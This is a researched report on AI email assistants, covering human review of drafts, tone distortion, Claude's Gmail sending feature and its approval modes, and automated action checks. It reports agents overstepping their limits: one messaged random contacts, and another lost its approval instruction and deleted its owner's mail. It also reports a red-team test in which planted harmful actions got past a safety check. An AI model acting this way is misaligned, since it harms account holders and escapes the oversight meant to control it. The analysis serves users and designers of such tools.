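If an assistant writes 100 drafts a day, 2% of them are faulty, and reviewers miss 65% to 75% of the faulty ones, then 1.3 to 1.5 faulty messages go out each day. Without review, as under a standing permission, the miss rate *m* is 100% and both faulty drafts go out. Review at Biro's miss rates therefore stops about one faulty message every two days.

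| Faulty drafts per 100 | Sent after review | Stopped by review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 to 15 | 5 to 7 |
| 5 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.18 |

The 2% is an assumption. For comparison, *Flow-by-Flow* cites rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions in AI-written clinical summaries. The calculation also doesn't account for discarded drafts, which harm no one. Clinicians in live trials ignored most of their drafts, so a hospital would send fewer errors than its total number of drafts suggests.

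Review stops the most errors when drafts are often wrong, but whether it is worth the time also depends on how much time a missed error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates this for an AI model that checks another model's drafts. Checking every line takes nine lookups at three minutes each, or 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Full checking therefore saves time when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts are faulty.

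The same calculation applies when a person does the checking. Suppose the consultant needs one minute to check a draft against the thread and her calendars, and a wrong date takes her an hour of apologies and rearranging to fix. A perfect check saves her time if more than 1/60 of the drafts, about 1.7%, are wrong. If the check catches only a third of the errors, the threshold rises to 5%. When a message concerns a possible blood clot, a missed error is so harmful that checking is worthwhile even when errors are extremely rare.

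The table uses the same miss rate however rare errors are, but reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when they are rarer. In Biro's experiment, 22% of the drafts were faulty, far more than most people would tolerate in their own mail. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research in which people watching for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showing that people, including newly trained airport screeners, often miss rare items in visual searches. Biro's team suspected a similar effect even in their short test, because most of the drafts were fine.

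Unlike someone watching a screen, the consultant has her own reasons to read a reply to a client. But if she has approved 200 good drafts in a row, she has learned that checking is usually a waste of time.

This can do only limited damage, because a miss rate of two thirds can rise by at most half, to 100%. If a new model makes a third as many errors as the old one, fewer faulty messages go out even if the consultant stops reading. For instance, if 2% of drafts are faulty and the consultant misses 90% of them, 1.8 faulty messages go out a day instead of 1.3 to 1.5. That is still far below the 13 to 15 that go out when 20% of drafts are faulty. Better drafts can therefore reduce the number of errors sent while making the review nearly worthless. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to see.

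Rare errors also make the miss rate hard to measure. At an error rate of 0.5%, someone who reviews 100 drafts a day sees about ten faulty ones in a working month, and she won't know which they were. Planted errors would solve this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in their AI agents' work and count how many get past both automatic monitors and human reviewers. It compares this to the practice in medical laboratories, which have to test samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them alongside samples from real patients.

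An office could do the same with mail if its software kept the planted errors from going out. Adding three planted errors per 100 drafts to the two real ones would also make errors more than twice as common, which might keep reviewers more alert, though that is a guess based on the research on rare signals. But the consultant would spend part of her day correcting mistakes the software had made on purpose, and she might start to wonder which of her drafts were tests.

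## Tone and sincerity in AI-written messages

A consultant who has an AI assistant draft an email to a client can check the day it names against her calendar. She has no similar record for checking the tone, because how warm or firm the message should be depends on what she means and how she gets on with the client. Tone is also hard for her to judge because she knows what she wants to say and may read that meaning into the draft, while the client sees only the words.

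### Three ways a draft can sound wrong

An AI-written draft can be too formal or too casual for the relationship. For example, a consultant and her client have worked together for eight years and usually write to each other in half-sentences. Her assistant drafts a reply that begins, "Thank you for reaching out. I would be delighted to accommodate your request." Nothing in it is untrue, but the sudden formality may make the client wonder whether he has annoyed her.

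An AI-written draft can also express feelings the sender doesn't have. Suppose a consultant's client has postponed three times, and the assistant drafts a reply that says, "I'm so sorry for any inconvenience this has caused." The consultant isn't sorry, and she was the one inconvenienced. If they later argue about why the project ran late, the client can point to her written apology.

A draft can also be firmer than the sender intends. She means to try for Friday, but the assistant writes, "You'll have the report on Friday." If she would prefer to keep Thursday's meeting but would move it if pressed, the assistant might write, "Unfortunately, I can't move the meeting." Checking the draft against the thread won't reveal the problem, because the promise isn't false when she sends it.

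Language models tend to write in ways that make some of these faults more likely. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, built a game in which the player writes difficult emails as a human resources officer. In one task, the player has to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. Across more than 600 emails, the models' messages were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. Models also made people's emails more formal and empathetic when rewriting them. One model, Qwen 3, couldn't produce a curt, informal email on request until the researchers gave it examples.

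That tone suits messages from a personnel department, but not a note to an old client or a complaint that needs to be blunt. An agent that imitates the user's past mail may get the tone right more often. But it can't determine whether the consultant is sorry this time from how she usually apologises.

People may also like a polite text that gives the wrong impression. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), raters consistently preferred the LLMs' replies in open-ended tasks, although the LLMs used politeness differently from people. The researchers warn that this difference could cause misunderstandings when the reader needs to know exactly what the writer thinks.

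### Do senders notice?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often senders catch tonal errors in AI drafts. Most studies of tone measure how recipients react. Others record what senders edit or accept, which can't show which errors they missed.

The closest study is of political writing. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their views on issues such as immigration and climate policy. Each person rated their agreement with a statement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated both paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

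Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most changes were small. Readers found the same writers more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), friendlier (4.5 points), more extreme in their opinions (4.5 points) and less angry in the AI versions, which included any edits. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, yet writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. When they did, just over half said it was because it reflected their opinion better.

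These writers may have missed the change in tone, or they may have noticed it and accepted it in exchange for a clearer paragraph. To test this, Röttger and colleagues gave a new group warnings, such as that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk is an unlikely explanation. But the warnings didn't point to any particular sentence, so people may have known about the tendency without noticing it in their own drafts.

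The distortion was smaller when writers gave the AI more input. Averaged over 20 rating scales, it was about 10 points when the model had only a number or a list of reasons, and about 5 when it rewrote a full paragraph. The AI writes a proactive draft without any input from the sender about that message, so the tone may be further from what she would have written. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't include email or agents that had read the writer's old messages.

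Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. In a second method, the model wrote several versions, and software trained on readers' ratings chose the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Writers had liked how confident and clear the AI made them seem, and the chosen versions weakened that effect. A company that judges its drafts by how many people send them would therefore have little reason to adopt this method.

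*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people often edit AI email drafts before sending them, although it used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. In the experiment, 120 people played legislators' staff and answered three letters from constituents. A third could generate whole drafts, a third could call up single sentences, and the rest had no help. Those with whole drafts took 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 15.8 for those with sentences and 16.4 for those without help. The group with whole drafts sent about a quarter of them unedited.

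Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the reply was written | Average rating |
|---|---|
| By a person, starting from a whole draft | 0.69 |
| By GPT-3, with no editing | 0.62 |
| By a person, with suggested sentences | 0.60 |
| By a person, without AI | 0.57 |
| Standard automatic reply | 0.24 |

The difference between the top two rows suggests that people improved the drafts by editing them. It doesn't show that they corrected the tone, because a reply can be helpful and reasonable without expressing what the sender meant. The participants were also writing on behalf of an imaginary legislator, so they had no intentions of their own that a draft could misstate.

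The missing experiment would have to ask each sender, before she saw a draft, to rate how warm, apologetic and firm she meant to be. Researchers would add errors of tone to some drafts, such as changing "I'll try for Friday" to "You'll have it on Friday", and count how many she left in. The recipient, ideally someone who knows her, would then rate the message on the same scales. A second group would write without AI drafts, because people also misjudge the tone of emails they write themselves.

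Asking senders about their intentions before they see the draft might make them more careful than usual. Asking afterwards would avoid this, but the draft might have changed their answers.

### Drafts and the sender's own views

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found that a writing assistant can influence its users' opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, much as Smart Compose does. The researchers had secretly instructed the model behind it, GPT-3, to argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad.

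People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote without one. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, since the assisted writers wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post were affected. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those with no assistant. The assistant that criticised social media had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant, and more than half of those who disagreed with the assistant called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

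GPT-3 is now outdated, but people's attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position in two later experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after they wrote made no difference. Naaman also worked on the 2023 study, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

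Researchers biased all these assistants on purpose. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, describes its opinionated assistant as an extreme case that makes the process easier to see. Help that changes only the tone of a message may not have this effect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI rephrased people's messages during political discussions to make them more polite and attentive. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, but policy positions did not shift systematically.

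None of these studies tested whether a draft can change someone's mind about a client. The consultant probably has firmer views about her own diary than most people have about social media. But if she is undecided when she opens the client's request and sees the draft "Of course, happy to move it", she may conclude that she is happy to move it. She can check the draft's tone only against her own intention, which the draft would then have helped to form.

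### How recipients react

Recipients often like AI-assisted messages better but their senders less, depending on what they know about the AI's involvement. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues found both reactions in one experiment (*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, 2023). They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue in a chat app and randomly gave some of them Google's suggested replies. Suggestions made up about 14% of the messages sent, and people who had them sent 10% more messages per minute.

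Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used suggestions. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner, and the less close they felt. But their guesses were only weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22). Actual use improved two of these ratings, making partners seem more cooperative and participants feel closer to them. The evidence about actual use is stronger because the study randomly assigned who had suggestions. The link between suspicion and lower ratings is only a correlation, and people may be quicker to suspect a partner who already seems cold.

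The effect on positive language was less consistent. In this experiment, people wrote more positively when their partner used more suggestions. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, Google's suggestions didn't make conversations significantly more positive than no suggestions. Deliberately negative suggestions did make conversations more negative, but the difference almost disappeared when Hohenstein and colleagues left out the suggested messages.

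Later studies of whole messages fit the same pattern. Röttger and colleagues measured trust by having readers divide 20 pence between themselves and a paragraph's writer, who could return some of it. The readers didn't know that AI had helped with some of the paragraphs, and they gave 1.6 pence more to writers who had used it. The increase was 2.5 pence when the AI had changed the impression the paragraph gave of its writer a lot, and 0.6 pence when it had changed that impression little.

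In *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman studied how readers react when they know AI helped write a message. They surveyed 1,100 professionals, according to Asianet Newsable. Participants read a congratulatory message, which is a hard test because it contains almost nothing except goodwill. The level of AI help was low, medium or high, ranging from light editing to writing most of the text from a short prompt.

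Participants generally found the messages professional and effective, but PsyPost reports that managers who used AI seemed less sincere, caring and confident. In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman says that managers who use medium or high levels of AI help put their trustworthiness at risk, even in routine messages. According to CORDIS, people rated their own use of AI about the same at every level but were more sceptical when a supervisor used the same amount. Fu found a similar double standard: participants given whole drafts were keen to use the tool for their own email but less comfortable with their legislators using it. Senders who ask themselves whether they would mind receiving such a message may therefore underestimate how much the recipient will mind.

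Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, offer an explanation. They suggest that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, whether the evidence is good or bad. Participants in their first study read an apology or an accusation from a fictional friend, then rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write that way. The score is

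warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of the sender's warmth. An apology rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one would score 0.8. If a label changed those ratings to 6 and 4, the score would fall to 0.6. ChatGPT wrote all the messages, including the unlabelled ones, so any difference came from the label rather than the wording.

In one study, labelling messages as AI-assisted made apologies weaker evidence of warmth and accusations weaker evidence of coldness. In a second study, labels made people who sent thanks or apologies seem less warm, but not people who bragged or blamed. The two studies had 399 participants in total, and both used invented scenarios. If labels work by making a message weaker evidence of what its sender is like, visible AI help hurts the consultant most when she is thanking or apologising, and might even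 soften a complaint.

In ordinary mail, the client usually doesn't know whether AI helped. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested this with 647 Americans who read an email in one of four scenarios. Some knew that AI had written it, some knew that a person had, some knew only that AI was a possibility, and the rest had no information about it. If readers took the possibility of AI into account, their impression of the sender should be a weighted average:

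impression = P(human) × impression if human + P(AI) × impression if AI

Suppose readers give a sender 80 points for a message they know she wrote and 50 for one they know AI wrote. If they think there is a 40% chance that AI wrote a message, they should give her 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. In the experiment, readers with no information about AI use judged senders almost exactly as if the senders had written the email themselves. Readers who knew that AI might have been used still judged senders too generously. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI tools to write messages in the previous two weeks.

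The penalty for known AI use is common but not universal. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a clear penalty in a survey experiment with 547 people, both for messages that AI had written and for those it had only helped with. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports no penalty. In the Duke study of patients, a notice naming AI lowered satisfaction only slightly. *Human 2.0?*, a review of this research, suggests that people object more to the sender handing over personal effort than to AI itself. That would explain why AI use hurts a manager's congratulations more than an answer about a prescription.

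These results give senders a reason not to disclose that they used AI, and without that disclosure, recipients have little chance of correcting a false impression. If the client doesn't suspect that AI drafted the email, he will take its stiff opening as coldness from the consultant and its apology as her admission of fault.

### People who gain from a draft

Some people's own wording gives a false impression of them. A friendly learner of Japanese, for example, can seem distant because she chose the wrong verb ending. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that native speakers rated Japanese emails by second-language writers lower than those by native writers. The gap was largest for fluency, and about half as large for the writer's apparent status and for solidarity, the social side of the impression.

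Röttger's results suggest that an AI draft could close some of this gap. When AI had helped, the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. The people who came across worst on their own also gained most. Those who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18 points for confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. This evidence is indirect, because the study recruited a cross-section of British adults and didn't look separately at people writing in a second language.

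Such writers may also be judged less harshly if the recipient finds out they used AI. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the sender had used AI. The effect was weaker when the sender had written the apology and used AI only to translate it or correct its grammar.

Drafts can also help people who find a particular message hard to write. In Nguyen's game, people's own emails succeeded 23.5% of the time, while emails from the two best models succeeded 48% and 54% of the time. Having a model rewrite a person's email usually improved it, and some combinations did better than either the person or the model alone. However, GPT-4o played the employees and judged the results, and a real employee might have found these emails too smooth.

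*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* cites earlier work in which users of AI writing help reported less anxiety. For *From Content to Strategy* (2026), researchers interviewed 26 people who had asked AI how to handle difficult conversations, mostly in close relationships. They said the AI calmed them, showed them other points of view and kept conflicts from escalating. They used its advice to work out what they wanted to say, then put it in their own words. An assistant that drafts a message unprompted supplies the words without the user first working out what they want to say.

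People writing in a second language may benefit most from an AI draft, but they may also have the most trouble reviewing it. A writer who can't tell that her own email sounds abrupt may not notice that the draft sounds servile. Having the draft translated into her first language before she sends it would probably reveal a promise she didn't mean to make, but a good translator would also correct the wrong level of politeness, so she wouldn't see it.

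## Claude in Gmail: from reading to sending

The physicians and other writers in these studies often missed a draft's faults, but they could all read it before it went out. Users of Anthropic's assistant Claude can now let it send email without reviewing the draft first. Claude reaches a mailbox through a connector, a link that the user sets up once in Claude's settings. The Gmail connector could at first only read mail, but since 18 August 2026 it has also been able to send it. Whether Claude asks before sending depends on a mode that the user may never have chosen.

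### Three stages

In spring 2025, Anthropic released a beta of its Google Workspace integration to paying customers, as VentureBeat's *Claude just gained superpowers* reported. Claude could search a user's mail and answer questions about what it found.

Drafting came next, but its date is unclear because Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) have no entry for drafting or sending in Gmail. Kylon's *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans*, a vendor's blog post, describes sending as a step beyond the connector's existing ability to read messages and prepare drafts, so drafting must have arrived before August 2026. This stage is separate from a phone app feature that Anthropic announced in July 2025. Anthropic posted that the app could draft and send emails, but Jikguard's *You can use Claude AI's mobile app to draft emails* (2025) called this somewhat misleading,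 because the app only produced a template that the user had to review and send.

The third stage dates from 18 August, when Anthropic wrote on X, "Ask Claude to reply to a thread, and it drafts and sends the response" (post copied by TraeAI, 2026). Anthropic added that users control when Claude needs their approval. Claude can also forward messages.

Outlook users could send email through Claude six weeks earlier. According to the release notes, Anthropic added tools for drafting, sending and organising email to its Microsoft 365 connector on 7 July. An administrator had to consent to broader permissions before anyone could use them. Claude also has a separate Outlook add-in. Anthropic's setup instructions for it list Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, so the add-in can write drafts but not send them. Gmail has no permission that allows drafting without sending.

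As late as 23 October, Anthropic's documentation page *Gmail* still described the connector as read-only and said that Claude couldn't create, send or modify emails. An administrator who relied on that page could have enabled the connector believing it was harmless. The listing in the company's connector directory, also titled *Gmail*, names 24 tools, including ones for drafting, sending, replying to and forwarding messages.

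The directory lists no tool for sending a saved draft. If the consultant corrects a draft in Gmail and then asks Claude to send it, Claude apparently has to write a new message with the same text. She would be wise to check that the new message includes her correction.

### One reply in Manual and in Auto mode

Suppose the consultant has connected Gmail and her calendar and types, "Reply to the client about Thursday and offer a time next week." Claude finds the thread, checks her calendar and writes a reply offering Tuesday at ten.

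In Manual mode, Claude asks for approval before each send, reply or forward, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. The consultant can therefore reread the thread, remember that she teaches on Tuesdays, and refuse to send the message. If she is at lunch, the client has to wait for a reply.

In Auto mode, an automated check reviews the action in her place. If the check finds nothing risky and her organisation doesn't require approval, Claude sends the reply without asking, so nothing prompts her to read it before the client receives it. If the check flags the message, Claude may try another route or ask her. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers Claude's browser extension, says that after repeated blocks Claude goes back to asking about every step.

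Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. A more ordinary problem is that a bad reply may not be the kind of risk the check is meant to catch. The guide's examples are prompt injection and data exfiltration, meaning that private information leaves the user's control. An offer of Tuesday at ten leaks nothing, and the consultant asked for it, so even a perfect safety check might let it through. The check could stop it only with information about her teaching.

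The settings that decide what happens to a reply are spread over several menus:

| Setting | What happens when Claude is about to send |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude asks the user every time |
| Auto | Claude sends unless the check flags the message or the organisation requires approval |
| Skip all approvals (browser extension and desktop app) | Claude sends, with no question and no check |
| "Always ask" on the sending tool, where available | The user approves each send, even in Auto mode |
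| "Blocked" on the sending tool | Claude can't send through the connector |

Anthropic tells people who want to approve each email before Claude sends it to choose Manual or "Always ask". A similar label, "Needs approval", may not have the same effect. In *Claude*, Hartherz gives instructions for limiting Claude's connectors and notes that a tool marked "Needs approval" in a user's own settings counts as allowed in Auto mode.

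Anthropic sells Team and Enterprise plans to organisations. According to its *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, the account's owner can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone, and members can't override the choice. For example, an owner can let Claude search and summarise email but not send it. Enterprise customers can also set limits by role, and Anthropic applies whichever limit is stricter.

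These limits apply only to the connector. Claude can also use Gmail's website through the browser extension, so an owner who has blocked the sending tool may also need to add Gmail's address to the extension's separate list of blocked sites.

### Headlines and the default

Several headlines in August gave the impression that Claude would now send email unasked. Schoon's headline, *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, accurately described what was possible, but his article reported further down that approval was the default. The headline of TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* included the phrase "without asking for permission", and that article also mentioned the default further down. Android Authority (2026) wrote that users could ask for a reply and Claude would draft and send it, which reads as if there were no step between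 drafting and sending.

At launch, users had to approve each message by default. They also had to ask for the reply, as TechRadar pointed out. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* described the default correctly and advised readers to keep it. It also raised the concern that a malicious extension might use a reported flaw in the browser extension to have Claude send mail without the user's knowledge.

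Some of the people TechRadar quoted had considered the consequences of a mistake. One didn't want Claude "hallucinating me into exposing my cost or another client's IP", and added that Claude could apologise but couldn't win the client back. Another joked that the hard part would be the apology email Claude sent next. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, an entry with AI-generated text in a database of AI incidents, classed the feature as a hazard and recorded no actual harm.

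The headlines have since become more accurate. Anthropic wrote in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro and Max plans for individuals and its Team plan. The promise of approval "by default" on the support page that Schoon quoted in August now reads "by default, outside Auto mode", which gives much less protection to someone whose sessions start in Auto mode.

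The new default has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, people who have already picked a mode keep it, and most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start in Manual. People who connected Gmail in August, read that Claude would ask first, and haven't checked the settings since are the most exposed to the change.

### Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is the closest match, because its "Don't ask again" option also removes the approval prompt. But that option covers only the current conversation, so the consultant would have to approve messages again the next morning. Claude's Auto mode carries over into new sessions. It also replaces the prompt with an automated check, which Microsoft's instructions for "Don't ask again" don't mention.

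Google has been more cautious inside Gmail, where Gemini's writing tools leave the user to send each message and have no approval prompt to switch off. Gmail users who want an assistant to send email for them can use Anthropic's Claude, which gets access through Google's own permissions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has automatic approval in place of the approval click. It has an Auto-review mode and a wider Full Access mode, and tests that Anthropic commissioned included both. These modes are for coding, so they don't show what approval ChatGPT requires before it sends an email.

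### How often people approve without looking

Anthropic's case for Auto mode is that people don't read approval prompts. Its figures all come from Claude Code, its programming tool, where most prompts are requests to run a command. No comparable figures seem to exist for prompts to send email.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to conclude that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of drafts if 98% of them were fine. Better evidence comes from the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Users reject 39% of those, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, though many of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted.

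The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also published how the two overlapped, so we can work out how much a person adds to the check. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Both blocked 137, and 110 got past both. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, a difference of about half a percentage point.

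Testers also got worse as they went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. The effect may be weaker in email, where the consultant might approve ten messages in a day, with other work in between. The experiment doesn't show whether fatigue builds up over a week at that pace.

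By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For these users, the alternative to Auto mode was often no review. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts", according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code's auto mode on by default*.

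Anthropic designed most of these tests and has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Claude gets more done when it doesn't have to stop. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own code. An analysis of real sessions avoids that problem. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

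The experiment's larger weakness as evidence about email is that the human reviewing a message often has information that an automated check lacks. In coding, the check had most of the information it needed, and the bored human added almost nothing. A command that would wipe a database looks dangerous even without any information about the user, but only the consultant would see a problem with the offer of Tuesday at ten.

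Biro's experiment with patient messages is closer to email, and the physicians in it caught about a third of the faulty drafts. That is poor, but it is more than twice the testers' rate, and the errors the physicians had to find were subtler than a destructive command.

There is better evidence that Auto mode protects against prompt injection, but in one test most of the protection came from the models themselves. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, trying to get the agent to leak data, commit fraud or phish for passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in Auto mode, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) also reported. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks off, so Auto mode could add little.

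A second outside firm, Apollo Research, planted harmful actions in records of coding work, and the check missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. This shows that a determined attacker can sometimes beat the check, but 7% isn't an estimate of the share of risky emails that would get through, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

### Should a routine reply need a click?

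Supporters of standing permission start with the most routine email. If the consultant's assistant answers "Did you get the invoice?" with "Yes, thank you", she gains almost nothing from approving the reply first. She would have approved it anyway, and a second email could correct any mistake. Requiring her approval may also keep the sender waiting until she lands.

The approval figures suggest a stronger argument for asking less often, since trivial prompts may use up the attention that important ones need. Someone who has approved 40 acknowledgements may click through the forty-first message too, even though it quotes a fee. If the assistant sent the acknowledgements without asking and checked only the fee with her, she would be more likely to read the question. Nobody has tested this with email, but the testers' decline over a long session is consistent with it.

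The argument against standing permission is that mistakes in sent messages are hard to undo. A programmer can often restore yesterday's version of the code, but the consultant can't make a client forget what he has read. If she apologizes afterwards, he will conclude either that she was careless or that she hadn't written the first email herself. And if the assistant agrees to a lower fee in her name, the client will expect that fee and probably won't care whether she approved the message.

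Anthropic partly agrees. In its permissions guide, it lists "messages sent as you" alongside money and important files as work with real consequences, and advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or consider going back to Manual. It is odd that Anthropic makes Auto mode the default in most apps while advising users not to rely on it for sending messages, which those apps can now do. To follow its own advice literally, Anthropic would leave Auto mode on for reading and labelling mail and make "Always ask" the default for sending.

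Each side can accept much of the other's evidence. People do stop reading prompts, so per-message approval protects the consultant less than it seems to. But the automated check was built to catch other mistakes, so relying on it instead of her approval removes a weak defence against wrong dates and adds almost none. Standing permission is easiest to defend where a wrong reply would be easy to correct, and that doesn't depend on how often she reads the prompts.

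### Permission for some messages only

An assistant could ask for approval before sending some messages and send others on its own. The connector already allows a rough version of this because replying, forwarding and sending a new message are separate tools. The owner of a Team account could allow replies, require approval for new messages, and block forwarding. If the reply tool writes only to people already on the thread, these settings would prevent Claude from sending the client's contract to a stranger without approval, though it could still send the client a wrong answer.

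A finer rule could use a list of addresses. The consultant might let the assistant send email to her two colleagues without asking, but have it ask before writing to anyone else. Ordinary code can compare an address with a list, so nothing in an incoming email could override the rule. Code can also detect an attachment and always ask before sending it, because the wrong file can do more damage than a wrong sentence. But both rules ignore the text of the message, so the assistant could still send a colleague something disastrous without asking.

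Rules about topic address that, but they are less reliable. The vendor Wooxy recommends on its blog that refunds, complaints and anything tied to a contract or a price change always go to a person. These categories are sensible, but the model has to recognise them. A client who writes "I suppose we should just leave it there, then" may be ending the contract, and the assistant may file the message under scheduling. Wooxy also suggests requiring approval for every message at first and loosening the rules slowly, after comparing five AI drafts with what the user would have written. Five drafts are enough to notice a wrong tone, but if 2% of drafts contain a factual error, there is about a 90% chance that none of the five will contain one (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

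Anthropic offers a similar choice in Slack, the workplace chat app. When a task needs one of the user's connectors, she can pick "Allow", and Claude then checks with her only before posting something that looks sensitive. With "Allow with review", she approves every result before it appears in the channel. According to Anthropic, she can save either answer for future tasks. How well the first option protects her depends on how well Claude judges what is sensitive.

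Claude Code has a firmer check that would also suit email. In Auto mode, the check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. The user has to leave Auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own forbidden actions, and a law firm could use a similar rule to stop its assistant from writing to the other side's lawyers. The check could still fail to recognise a forbidden action, so a firm that wanted certainty would list the opposing lawyers' addresses and use ordinary code to block emails to them.

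## Messages nobody meant to send

An unintended send is a message the account holder didn't want sent, or didn't want sent to that recipient or in that form. Only a few cases are well documented. In one, an agent messaged people it had no apparent reason to contact. In another, an open-ended goal led several agents to write to strangers. In a third, a company's support program answered customers without anyone reading the replies. Another agent lost its owner's instruction to wait for approval and deleted her mail. An agent that can send email could lose the same instruction.

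A draft-only permission would have prevented the harm in some of these cases and made little difference in others.

### Too many recipients: Chris Boyd's contacts

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves and connect to their mail, chat apps and other services. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with it at the end of January 2026. He first had it collect news stories and email him a digest at 5:30 every morning. This standing permission carried little risk because it covered one message a day to Boyd himself.

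He then gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his account, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also messaged random contacts. Bloomberg Law published the story on 4 February as *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), and The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) has the full text.

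The article leaves out much of the information needed to find the cause. It doesn't give the text of the messages, the number of contacts who got one, or what Boyd had asked the agent to do in iMessage. It says he later changed OpenClaw's code to make it safer, but doesn't explain how he stopped the agent. A model may have composed 500 different messages, or a fault in the program may have sent the same one over and over.

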